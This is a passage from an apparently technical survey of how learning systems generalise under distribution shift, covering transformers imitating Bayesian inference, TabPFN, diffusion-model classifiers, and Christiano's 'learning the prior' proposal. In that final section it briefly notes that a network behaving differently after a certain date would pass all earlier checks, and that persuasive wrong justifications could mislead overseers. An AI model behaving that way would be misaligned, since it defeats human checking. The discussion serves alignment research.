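The transformer's errors rise steeply on tasks outside the training prior, but they stay below those of an exact Bayesian learner using that prior. This rise is therefore weak evidence that the transformer updates poorly. Least squares succeeds because it treats all coefficients as equally plausible, which amounts to using a much wider prior.

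Naim and colleagues also identify a limit that no choice of prior can remove. Many transformers end with a normalisation step, which rescales the internal values to a fixed size before the network answers. Naim and colleagues proved that such a network's output stays within a fixed bound whatever examples it receives. Each time the answers in the examples double, the ridge formula doubles its prediction, but a network with a bounded output eventually cannot. Removing the normalisation and retraining was not enough, and the error for coefficients between −10 and 10 rose from 27.06 to 35.98.

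They suspect that attention is also responsible. Attention gives each position j in the input a share

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵣ)

where zⱼ scores how well that position matches the question. With 40 positions, a score 2 points above all the others, if those are equal, receives a share of 16 per cent. A lead of 6 points raises the share to 91 per cent. When Naim and colleagues drew questions from nine times the practice range, the first layer of the network relied on the equivalent of only about 1.8 positions. A learner that effectively uses one or two examples cannot estimate a rule well.

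However, making the attention shares more equal did not fix the predictions, even when the researchers trained the network that way from the start. Several other forms of attention also failed. Concentrated attention accompanies the errors but may not be their main cause. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) offers another hint that architecture matters. Transformers were fragile when the answers came from an unfamiliar distribution, while gradient descent was not. A network built from convolutions, applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error than the transformer.

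### Practising on more extreme rules

A designer can also prepare for unfamiliar rules by including more extreme ones in practice. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analysed how quickly an exact Bayesian learner finds a rule that its prior considers unlikely. After T examples, the part of their error bound that depends on the prior is proportional to

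log(1/π(θ*)) / T

where π(θ*) is the prior density at the true rule. Like the mixture bound, it charges the learner for giving the truth little weight.

For a rule ten standard deviations from the prior mean, log(1/π(θ*)) is about 51 under a normal prior. Student's t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, meaning that it produces extreme values more often. Under a t prior with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the figure is about 10, so the learner needs roughly a fifth as many examples to make this term equally small. The t prior does worse on less extreme rules. At two standard deviations, the figure is 3.7 under the t prior and 2.9 under the normal prior.

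Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear rules drawn from normal and heavier-tailed distributions, with up to 64 examples per task. Training on the normal distribution worked best under small shifts, and training on heavier tails worked best under large ones. The same pattern appeared when the transformers predicted the next value of a randomly fluctuating quantity that tends to return to an average. But heavy tails require more training tasks, because a small sample contains few extreme rules. Their advantage under large shifts disappeared when the number of training tasks was limited.

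### Tables of real data

The most practical use of this method is for tables, such as medical records or loan applications. TabPFN, a "prior-data fitted network", is a transformer trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. It takes a new dataset as input and predicts in one pass, with no further training (*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, 2026). The program that generates the synthetic tables acts as the prior. It uses structural causal models, in which equations specify how some variables influence others, so the prior includes a version of the human expectation that data have causes.

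The usual method for tabular data is gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together the predictions of many small trees of yes-or-no questions. The original TabPFN outperformed them on datasets of up to 1,000 rows, according to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that later models of this kind often beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized datasets. Neither comparison involves a distribution shift.

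*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, on 49 datasets. On undisturbed data, TabPFN scored 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828, a lead of 0.026. Under eight artificial disturbances, TabPFN's lead ranged from 0.014 to 0.046, and in one case it could have been due to chance. The most damaging disturbance lowered both scores by about the same amount, to 0.756 for TabPFN and 0.737 for XGBoost. TabPFN thus mostly kept its existing lead rather than being less sensitive to shifts.

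Evidence from natural shifts is more limited. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. When the examples and test cases came from the same state, TabPFN scored 79.6 on average and 66.8 for the worst-served group. When they came from different states, these scores fell to 78.2 and 64.2. A newer version, TabPFN-3.5, had nearly identical scores. Additional training designed to protect the weaker groups raised the cross-state score for the worst-served group to 76.9, so the synthetic prior had left considerable room for improvement. The tests did not include boosted trees.

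*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a broader comparison, covering nine models and real shifts in data on credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. It calls the robustness of these models underexplored, which is a reason not to assume that their success on ordinary benchmarks carries over to shifted data.

TabPFN's prior can also include change over time. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) added a second causal model that gradually alters the parameters of the first. The network is therefore trained on tables whose rules drift, and learns to predict later rows from earlier ones. Suppose the effect of a price rise on sales was 1.0 in one year, 1.1 in the next and 1.2 in the third. A learner whose prior assumes a fixed rule would estimate about 1.1 for the fourth year, while one whose prior assumes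 steady drift could estimate 1.3.

Helli and colleagues observe that no earlier method for tabular data had consistently outperformed ordinary training that ignores distribution shifts. Their design adds information that ordinary training lacks, but this helps only if real changes resemble the simulated ones. For example, expecting steady drift would make predictions worse if the effect fell back to 1.0 in the fourth year.

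### How large a shift the imitation can withstand

A mathematical guarantee seems at first to contradict the failures under shift. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved that a transformer's average squared distance from the true rule on shifted tasks is at most

4R √[(χ² + 1) ε] + 2B

Here R is the largest value the true rule can produce, and ε is how much the transformer's squared error exceeds that of the exact posterior on practice tasks. B is the exact posterior's average squared error on the shifted tasks. The quantity χ² measures the shift, and 1 + χ² is the ratio of each task's frequency in testing to its frequency in practice, averaged over test tasks.

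Enough practice and a large enough network can make ε as small as desired. The first term then almost vanishes, and the transformer learns about as fast as the exact posterior. Ma and colleagues also showed that, for the smooth functions they studied, even a method given the test distribution could not learn at a faster rate. In their simulations, with 5 inputs and 30 examples per task, errors were similar with and without a shift.

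The theorem does not specify how large the network must be or how much practice it needs, and it assumes that training finds the best network of its size. χ² can also grow extremely fast. If practice rules follow a normal distribution and the test distribution has the same shape but a different mean, χ² + 1 is about 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation, 55 for two and 8,100 for three. To keep the first term unchanged under a shift of three standard deviations, the network's excess error in practice would have to be 8,100 times smaller. If the test includes tasks that practice could never produce, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Ma and colleagues say further training may be necessary in this case.

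The noise experiment of Liu and colleagues shows how demanding these conditions can be. Under their practice distribution, only about 1 task in 10¹⁷ has a noise standard deviation of 4 or more. An exact learner needs only a tiny prior probability, because evidence can multiply it many times over. A network has to learn its response from practice tasks, and almost certainly none of the 65,536 tasks in the larger practice pool had that much noise.

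Rare tasks do not always lead to failure. Tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5 or less also make up only about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵ of the transformers' practice distribution, yet the transformers departed less from the exact answer there. Still, an imitated posterior is most likely to fall short of an exact one when the prior allows the true rule but practice contains almost nothing like it.

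## Recognising images by inference in a generative model

TabPFN and similar networks learn to output a posterior without calculating one. A generative image classifier instead models how images with each label look, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label of a new image. A standard network maps an image straight to a label. Generative classifiers have beaten standard networks on several tests of distribution shift. Some also share people's tendency to recognise objects by shape, though that doesn't seem to be what makes them robust.

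### Bayes' rule over labels

A standard classifier is discriminative, meaning that it learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x, directly. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given the label, and then calculates

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

The hypotheses here are the labels y. Their prior p(y) is usually uniform, so any human-like expectations about how objects look have to be part of the likelihood p(x | y).

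Suppose the sorting camera finds a brown patch on 99 per cent of bruised apples and 1 per cent of sound ones. In training, 90 per cent of bruised apples and 10 per cent of sound ones lay in blue crates. If the two cues are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, the odds that a brown-patched apple in a red crate is bruised are 99 × (0.1/0.9), or 11 to 1, because the patch is a more reliable cue than the misleading crate colour.

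With unlimited data, a discriminative network could reach the same odds, because both methods estimate the same p(y | x). The two can differ when data are limited, because a discriminative network can classify most training images correctly from the crates alone, and those images then contribute little to further training. A generative classifier also has to account for the brown patch, because it models the whole image.

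### Using a diffusion model as a classifier

A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, learns to remove noise from pictures. Training mixes each image x with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) ε

where aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image xₜ and the label y, and predicts the noise.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) describes how to turn such a model into a classifier without further training. The classifier adds noise to the test image and predicts that noise once for each candidate label. It repeats this with other samples of noise and chooses the label with the smallest average squared error,

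average of ‖ε_θ(xₜ, y) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. The right label tells the network what kind of picture lies under the noise, so it should reduce the error. The average error stands in for −log p(x | y), which is too hard to calculate exactly. It comes from a bound on that quantity, and nothing guarantees that the bound is equally tight for every label.

Classification depends only on how the model ranks the labels, so the model need not produce good pictures. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a generative classifier on photographs of faces. It classified hair colour with 90 per cent accuracy while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws. The method is slow, however, because with two labels and 100 samples of noise it runs the network 200 times per image, whereas a discriminative classifier runs its network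 once.

### People and networks on distorted images

In experiments published in 2018, people recognised noisy, blurred and otherwise distorted photographs much better than the networks of the time. Work published in 2019 added images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture. People average 96 per cent, while a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scores 21 per cent after training on ImageNet.

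Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) extended these tests to 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and rotated photographs, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people and compared them with 52 networks. The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. Networks with fairly standard designs improved greatly when trained on 14 million to 940 million images instead of about 1 million, and some then exceeded average human accuracy. However, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.

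Changing the training method without adding data helped less. Self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, mostly did no better than ordinary ones. One family of these networks handled noise and low contrast unusually well, but ordinary networks did equally well when trained on the same altered images.

Even the more accurate networks often made different mistakes from people. Geirhos and colleagues measured this by error consistency, which is

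(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two judges agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, chance alone produces 82 per cent agreement. Agreement of 91 per cent then gives a score of 0.5. On 12 of the 17 sets, greater accuracy did not make a network's errors more human. On the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting textures, the most accurate networks also made the most human-like errors.

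### Generative classifiers on the same images

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, ran these tests on three text-to-image generators. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, while Parti builds an image piece by piece. The researchers gave each model the phrase "A bad photo of a", followed by each label in turn. The table compares these generators with discriminative networks and with CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions.

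| Model | Shape bias | Average accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one phrase per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 phrases per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a transformer trained on 4 billion images | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ViT-L, a transformer trained on 14 million images | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
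| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

All three generators had a human-level shape bias, and Imagen's errors were the most human-like of any model tested. Imagen's accuracy was close to people's, although two discriminative transformers scored higher. The generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They also struggled to draw them on request, so the weakness probably lies in their model of images.

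These results do not isolate the effect of generative classification, because the models differ in size, training images, resolution and the way they process text. Imagen's advantage over ResNet-50 could come from broader training, since ResNet-50 learned from far fewer images. But greater size or more data cannot explain why the generators have a higher shape bias than ViT-22B, which is larger and learned from more images than they did.

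### Does a preference for shape cause robustness?

Diffusion training may produce the shape bias by hiding fine detail under noise. Jaini and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on images with similar noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 57 per cent, but its average accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. Adding noise to the test images as well raised the shape bias further and lowered accuracy to 43 per cent. That drop is harder to interpret, because noise at test time also hides information needed to recognise the images.

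Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, gave a similar result. Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training always produced a higher shape bias, but also made networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50 per cent. Conversely, using 80 phrases for each label instead of one lowered CLIP's shape bias from 80 to 57 per cent and raised its accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent.

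A preference for shape is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for high average accuracy on distorted images, though it may help with particular distortions. Across the models that Jaini and colleagues examined, shape bias had a correlation of 0.59 with accuracy on blurred images. This correlation does not establish a cause, but texture is a poor guide when an image is blurred or reduced to an outline, because little of it remains. Across the full range of distortions, shape preference mostly accompanies robustness rather than causing it, and there is better evidence that broader training improves robustness.

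### Avoiding shortcuts

Li and colleagues controlled the training data much more closely when they tested generative classifiers. They trained both kinds of classifier from random weights on the same examples. Four of their five tests used images, and the fifth used online comments. In most of the tests, a misleading cue usually matched the label in training. For example, waterbirds usually appeared against water, and few of the blond people were men.

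The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" means the group of test examples on which the classifier did worst, except for the tissue slides, where it means images from a new hospital. The remedies are three established methods for reducing a discriminative network's reliance on shortcuts, for example by giving more weight to examples that an earlier network got wrong.

| Task | Standard, familiar | Generative, familiar | Standard, shifted | Best remedy, shifted | Generative, shifted |
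|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair or not | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier was the most accurate on shifted data in every task, but the gains have different explanations. On birds and satellite images, it was also more accurate on familiar data, and its shifted accuracy was in line with that of discriminative networks with the same familiar accuracy. On hair and comments, its shifted accuracy was higher than its familiar accuracy would predict. Those are also the two tasks where the best remedy, sampling each label equally often, came closest to it.

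A uniform prior over labels may explain some of that similarity. The generative classifier gave each comment the label under which its text was most probable, which treats toxic and harmless comments as equally common. If toxic comments are rare, this raises accuracy on them and lowers accuracy overall, even if the classifier hasn't learned anything more useful about the comments.

The diffusion model had 395 million weights, against 26 million in the smallest discriminative image network. Larger discriminative networks rarely did better, so size alone probably does not explain the diffusion model's advantage. The diffusion model also used an image compressor trained on outside data. Replacing it with one trained only on the task's images raised accuracy under distribution shift to 93.8 per cent on tissue slides but lowered it to 61.7 per cent on birds. The bird score was still nearly twice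 the standard network's, but some of the original advantage on birds apparently came from the outside data.

Li and colleagues made a closer comparison on the comment task by training the same transformer in two ways. With the label at the start of each comment, the network learned p(x | y). With the label at the end, it learned to predict the words without the label and then the label from the words. Both versions had to model the whole text. Accuracy on the worst group was 61.4 per cent with the label first and 35.4 per cent with the label last. Model size cannot explain the gap, because both versions used the same transformer. Nor can a large difference in computation, because the label-first version needs only one pass for each of the two labels. The uniform label prior may account for part of the gap.

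During training, examples that matched the misleading cue soon stopped affecting the discriminative network's weights but continued to affect the generative network's. This supports the idea that a generative classifier keeps learning after it has found a shortcut.

A simple model shows when the approach should fail. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that treats each class as a normal distribution. A reliable feature averaged 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A misleading feature had size B and the correct sign 90 per cent of the time. When features are independent within each class, the generative method gives each one the weight

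difference between class averages / variance within a class

With unlimited data, the reliable feature's weight is 2/0.15², or about 89. The misleading feature's weight is 1.6B/0.36B², so it contributes about 4.4 to the score whatever its size. The reliable feature therefore easily outweighs the misleading one when the two disagree. In the experiments, the generative method almost ignored the misleading feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same.

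If the reliable feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, and the method gets only about 63 per cent of the conflicting cases right, even with unlimited data. An exact calculation would give the misleading feature log odds of ln 9, or 2.2, and get about 84 per cent right. The generative method does worse because it treats a two-valued feature as normally distributed. In the experiments with this larger spread, it did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Inference in a generative model therefore helps when the cue that stays reliable after the shift is also the most consistent one in training, and when the model describes the cues well.

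### Repeated inference or a single pass

Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, compared two ways of doing inference in a generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes an image by a short code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Ordinarily, an encoder network estimates the code in a single pass. Vafaii and colleagues replaced the encoder with repeated corrections. For a simple linear decoder Φ, each correction is

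u ← u + Φᵀ(x − Φz)

where x is the image, z is the current code, Φz is the reconstructed image, and u controls the values that z is likely to take. If the reconstruction lacks a stroke, the difference x − Φz is large there, and the correction strengthens the parts of the code that produce such a stroke.

On ordinary handwritten digits, the repeated method reconstructed images with about a sixth of the single-pass model's error. But a simple classifier that used the codes was slightly more accurate with those from the single-pass model (97.9 per cent) than with those from the repeated method (96.5 per cent).

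For the shifted tests, Vafaii and colleagues used more complex decoders and trained the models only on upright digits. When they rotated the digits by up to 180 degrees, the repeated method reconstructed them best and classified them most accurately. The single-pass model reconstructed them much worse but came second in classification, ahead of hybrid models that refine an initial single-pass estimate, so more repetition did not always improve recognition.

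The repeated method also gave the best reconstructions of characters from two other collections, EMNIST and Omniglot, and the highest classification accuracy on EMNIST. The researchers did not test classification on Omniglot, which was used to test Bayesian Program Learning, because it has more than 1,000 characters. Good reconstructions are weaker evidence than correct labels, since the method even reconstructed photographs of natural scenes fairly well after training only on digits, and that does not mean it could recognise anything in them.

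The repeated method ran for up to 1,000 steps per image, so it used far more computation than a single pass, although the single-pass model had twice as many weights in the matched design. The repeated method's decoder also learned small oriented edges that can combine into many shapes, while the single-pass model learned whole digits or large pieces of them. The repeated method could generalise better because of these reusable parts instead of the extra steps. Training a new single-pass encoder for the repeated method's decoder would help to separate the two explanations, because both methods would then use the same parts.

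## Taking the prior from human language and judgement

For most of the learners described so far, a designer wrote down the prior or chose practice tasks to teach it. People can also supply a prior more directly, by describing things in words or by judging which rules are plausible. Researchers have used descriptions to train agents on small puzzles, and judgements to fit a prior over rules written in English. A more ambitious proposal is to have people judge all the background assumptions behind a network's predictions, but this appears to be untested.

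### Human descriptions as an extra training target

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's descriptions could give a neural network human-like expectations about patterns. Each pattern was a 4 × 4 board whose squares were each red or white, giving 65,536 possible boards. To find out which boards people expect, the researchers covered one square and asked a participant which colour would fit a very simple rule. They then gave the completed board to the next participant with a different square covered, and so on. Boards that appeared often in these chains are ones people consider probable, and the researchers kept the 500 most frequent.

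For comparison, they trained a network to fill in covered squares on the human boards, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then used it to generate new boards by the same procedure, starting from random colours. The two sets had similar numbers of red squares, but the machine boards also reflected the network's predictions.

The learner was an LSTM agent that started with one red square showing and had to uncover the other red squares while uncovering as few white ones as possible. Although it trained only on human boards, it did better on the machine boards when tested on new boards of both kinds. People did better on the human boards.

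Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent a second task during training. While playing, it also had to predict a list of numbers that summarised a description of the hidden board. The quantity to minimise became

L_game + c × L_description

where L_game is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_description is the average squared error of the predicted numbers, and c sets the importance of the second task. Between 9 and 12 people had described each board, often in terms of lines, shapes or letters. The control was a set of synthetic descriptions that listed the row and column of every red square.

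The researchers also replaced the descriptions with programs for drawing the boards, generated by a program-search system called DreamCoder. One version used only basic commands, such as moving and turning a pen, while the other could store a frequently repeated sequence as a new command.

| Learner | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| People | Human |
| Agent with no extra target | Machine |
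| Agent that also predicts the board itself | No significant difference |
| Agent that also predicts synthetic descriptions | Machine |
| Agent that also predicts human descriptions | Human |
| Agent that also predicts programs with basic commands | No significant difference |
| Agent that also predicts programs with stored commands | Human |

Training to predict human descriptions gave higher scores on unfamiliar human boards than any other target. The synthetic descriptions specified every board completely, so the advantage of human descriptions over them probably came from how people group squares into larger patterns. Stored commands captured some of the same patterns. For example, one drew what people called a "U shape".

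Only the machine boards test the agent on a different distribution here, and training it to predict human descriptions made it do worse on them than training it with no extra target. The descriptions therefore improved generalisation to new boards of the kind people expect, but worsened it on boards that people find unnatural. The method would also be laborious in a richer environment, because people would have to describe many more situations.

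### Bayes' rule over English sentences

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023), the hypotheses are English phrases, such as "powers of two". For the number game, a language model proposes up to about 100 rules from the examples. It then translates each rule into a short Python program that computes which numbers up to 100 the rule accepts. Ellis's model uses Bayes' rule to update the prior P(C) of each distinct rule C to a posterior weight, then averages over the rules as Tenenbaum's model does.

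The likelihood allows for occasional exceptions. If a rule accepts |C| numbers, the probability of an example is (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100 when the rule accepts it and ε/100 when it does not. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the examples are 2, 8, 16, 64 and 63. "Powers of two" gives each of the first four a probability of 0.151 and gives 63 a probability of 0.001. "Numbers below 100" gives each of the five a probability of about 0.01. Together, the examples are still about 5,000 times as likely under "powers of two", although 63 is not a power of two.

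Sampling theory normally requires dividing each rule's weight by the probability that the language model proposes it. That probability is unavailable for the most capable models, so Ellis skips the division and counts repeated proposals once. A rule that the language model never proposes gets no weight, however plausible people would find it.

Ellis tried two priors. One was simply the probability that a small language model gives to the phrase. For the other, he used a network that turns a phrase into 384 numbers, φ(C), and set

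P(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

where θ contains an adjustable weight for each number. He chose θ to maximise

Σ [r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

where r is people's average rating of a test number, scaled from 0 to 1, and p is the model's prediction. Each term is largest when p equals r, so the fit rewards the model for matching people's uncertainty as well as their favourite answer. The participants only had to judge numbers. They never had to write down a rule.

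On ratings not used for tuning, the tuned prior matched the average of eight people very closely with only 50 to 100 proposals. The untuned prior did reasonably well. The match was much worse when the hypotheses were Python programs instead of English phrases, even with a tuned prior, and was also poor when the language model proposed rules without seeing the examples. DreamCoder considered 10,000 hypotheses per problem but still matched people less well. GPT-4, asked directly whether each number belonged, gave answers very different from people's.

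Lake and colleagues gained nothing by refitting the prior in Tenenbaum's model, but Tenenbaum had already chosen that prior by hand. Ellis, by contrast, started from a language model's preferences about text. Ellis's 384 features also let judgements about one rule affect similar rules, including rules absent from the human data.

### Judging sets of shapes

Ellis also used a second task because the number game has no right answers. Learners saw batches of up to five shapes and had to pick out those that fitted a hidden rule, such as "the largest blue object". They saw the right answers after each batch. The human data covered 1,596 people and 112 rules.

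In this task, the model also simulates forgetting by multiplying the log likelihood of an example seen j examples ago by (1 + j)^(−β). If β is 0.5, an example seen 15 examples ago counts a quarter as much as the latest one. This makes the model more like people, but it would handicap a machine that only had to find the right rule.

With 100 proposals per batch, the model explained 81 per cent of the variance in people's answers and came within 3 percentage points of their accuracy. It was more accurate than GPT-4 used alone. Tuning the prior was essential because the untuned version was too sensitive to how a rule was worded. When Ellis tuned the prior to give correct answers instead of the answers people gave, the model slightly exceeded human accuracy but predicted people's answers less well.

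A program learner matched people almost as closely, using 28 logical primitives that the dataset's designers had chosen for it. Its search made about a billion proposals and found about 45,000 distinct rules.

Ellis then tested two rules that were not in the dataset, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", on 16 new participants. People learned both quickly. With the prior fitted to the earlier data, the model correctly predicted that they would learn the majority rule after two batches. It needed four batches for the least common colour rule, while people needed three. The program learner could never have learned either rule because its primitives could not express them.

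This is a modest test of task shift, and the English hypotheses passed it because ordinary language already has words for these rules. But the shapes looked the same as before, and the number game used no numbers above 100. Ellis's results are therefore much stronger evidence that the model predicts people's judgements than that it handles unfamiliar inputs. The method can't yet process images, and Ellis doubts that it can find large systems of rules in its present form.

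### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano's proposal aims to predict what people would conclude about new data if they could first learn from a training set too large for anyone to read in full. Irving and Evan Hubinger discuss it in *Learning the smooth prior* under the names "learning the prior" and "imitative generalisation".

The scheme searches for a background text z, which might contain definitions, rules of thumb and estimates. The best text is the one that maximises

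log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the training examples. For the first term, people judge how plausible the text is. For the second, they judge how probable the label y is for the input x, assuming that the text is true. Neither judgement requires anyone to study the whole training set. Because there are far too many texts and examples for people to judge them all, networks learn to imitate their judgements during the search. The two terms are the logarithms of a prior and a likelihood, so the method finds the text with the highest posterior probability.

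Suppose the task is to name dog breeds, and every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. One candidate text says a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another says a picture is of a husky if its lower half is mostly white. Both texts lead people to the right labels on the training photographs, so the second term doesn't distinguish between them. People find the snow rule absurd, even if they have never seen a husky, so the first term favours the description of the dog.

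People then use the chosen text to label a random sample of the new photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. A final network learns to imitate these labels and then labels the remaining photographs. It never has to generalise from snow to grass, because its training photographs come from the same collection as the ones it will label, and networks are usually reliable under those conditions. Generalising from the old photographs to the new ones depends on people and the text.

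The data can still outweigh the prior. Suppose people consider the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. A breed is hard to describe in words and snow is easy to see, so people using the description might give the correct label a probability of 0.98 on each of 1,000 photographs, while people using the snow rule give it 0.99. The likelihoods then favour the snow rule by about 26,000 to 1, which makes it about 26 times as probable as the description even after including the prior. A human prior protects against a shortcut only if a sensible text explains the training data almost as well as the shortcut does.

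### Checking answers at random

Random sampling also lets people test the final network on the new data. If the network disagrees with people on 0.3 per cent of the photographs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one disagreement. This holds even if the original training data looked completely different. People normally couldn't run this test on questions that are too hard for them to answer unaided, but with the text they can work out an answer to compare with the network's.

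This is partly ordinary validation on held-out data, but it also requires that people be able to check an answer to any question the network might face. They might do so by producing their own answer or by examining the network's reasons, although a persuasive but wrong justification could mislead them.

These checks limit the average error but can easily miss rare failures, because they cover only a sample. A network that behaved differently after a certain date would also pass every check made before then, so the checks have to continue for as long as people use the network.

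The checks also compare the network with people who rely on the text, not with the correct labels. If the search had chosen the snow rule, people would mislabel the huskies on grass, the network would make the same mistakes, and every check would still pass.

### A text that nobody can read

A text containing everything a large network learns from its data could be far too long to read. People would need only the relevant passages to label a particular photograph, but they would have to consider the whole text to judge the prior P(z), because its statements can depend on one another.

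Irving and Hubinger illustrate the problem with several ways of saying that a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf. If each version has a probability of 0.9, the probability that four of them are all true is also about 0.9, because they are nearly the same claim. Adding "tomatoes are usually red", which also has a probability of 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.81. Treating all five statements as independent would give 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Sorting the statements by topic would not reliably solve this, since a language model can produce a gradual series of sentences from huskies to tomatoes, with no clear point where one topic ends.

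In the same discussion, Rohin Shah suggests debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. If the systems disagree about P(z), they split the text in half, identify the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach a single sentence. Shah accepts that a person could not immediately judge that sentence given the rest of the text, but he expects further debate, in which the systems quote from the text, to settle it. Irving replies that he doesn't know what such a debate would look like, and that a form people can check may not exist or may take work to find.

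Irving hopes that the probability of the whole text can be approximated from the probabilities of small groups of statements. This cannot always work. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of the statements "the first coin landed heads", "the second coin landed heads" and "the coins match" are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If "the coins differ" replaces the last statement, every pair still has probability 1/4, but the three can never be true together. A person who knew only the probabilities of pairs could not tell a possible text from a contradictory one. Irving hopes that such cases can be recognised, so that the system can express uncertainty about them.

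If someone found a way to judge the text as a whole, it could expose contradictions that don't show up when answers are judged separately. Irving gives an example from economics, without vouching for the economics. Suppose that a government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI system could recommend both policies in separate conversations without either one revealing the conflict, but a single text that supported both would contradict itself. Hubinger suggests letting one debating system cite how its opponent would have answered a different question, which could expose some of these conflicts.

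### Errors in the human prior

People may also give a readable text the wrong probability, particularly in an unfamiliar field. The probabilities they state are often unreliable. They may find it easier to say which of two texts is more plausible, and the search needs only these comparisons. But if people misjudge two texts whose predictions differ only on new data, the training data cannot correct the mistake. In a small-scale example of this risk, the agents that Kumar and colleagues trained on human descriptions did worse on boards that did not match people's expectations.

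The labels have a similar weakness. A person who has just read a few pages about dogs will probably label photographs less accurately than someone who has spent years looking at them, or than a network trained directly on the photographs. The scheme could therefore do worse than a standard network on familiar data. Supporters hope that debate or similar methods could help people use a much larger text to go beyond their own knowledge, but people would then again face the problem of judging a text that nobody can read.

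### Whether the network's own prior returns

A designer could avoid writing out an enormous text by having a network produce any passage on request. The text would then exist only in the network's weights, which Irving considers likely. Gradient descent would have to find those weights, and its own inductive bias would determine which network it found among those that people judge equally plausible. The scheme could therefore bring back the preferences it was supposed to replace.

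People might try to judge the weights through notes that explain what each part of the network does, but the notes could be wrong. A part that detects snow could have the note "detects huskies", and its behaviour would match that note on the training photographs, where every husky stands on snow. To reject the note, people would need to see that the part ignores ears, fur and tails, so the scheme would depend on tools for understanding the inside of a network.

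The networks that imitate human judgements during the search can also make mistakes. The search looks for texts with high scores, so it may find one that a network rates highly but that people would reject. As a precaution, the proposal includes continuing to ask people about the texts the search is currently considering and retraining the networks on their answers.

### What researchers have tried

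Ellis came closest to testing the first half of the proposal, using problems where each text is a single phrase. His prior came from human judgements, but a program calculated the likelihood, so nobody had to judge how probable an answer would be if a rule were true. He also did not ask people to apply the chosen rules to data from a new distribution, and he did not train a final network on their labels.

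In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a language model instead of people generates complete hypotheses in ordinary language and predicts the label of each example under each one. The method then weights the hypotheses by how often those predictions are correct. If each correct prediction multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 0.9 and each wrong one by 0.1, a hypothesis that gets 18 of 20 examples right receives 9³, or 729, times the weight of one that gets 15 right. For a new input, the method predicts the label with the most total weight across the hypotheses.

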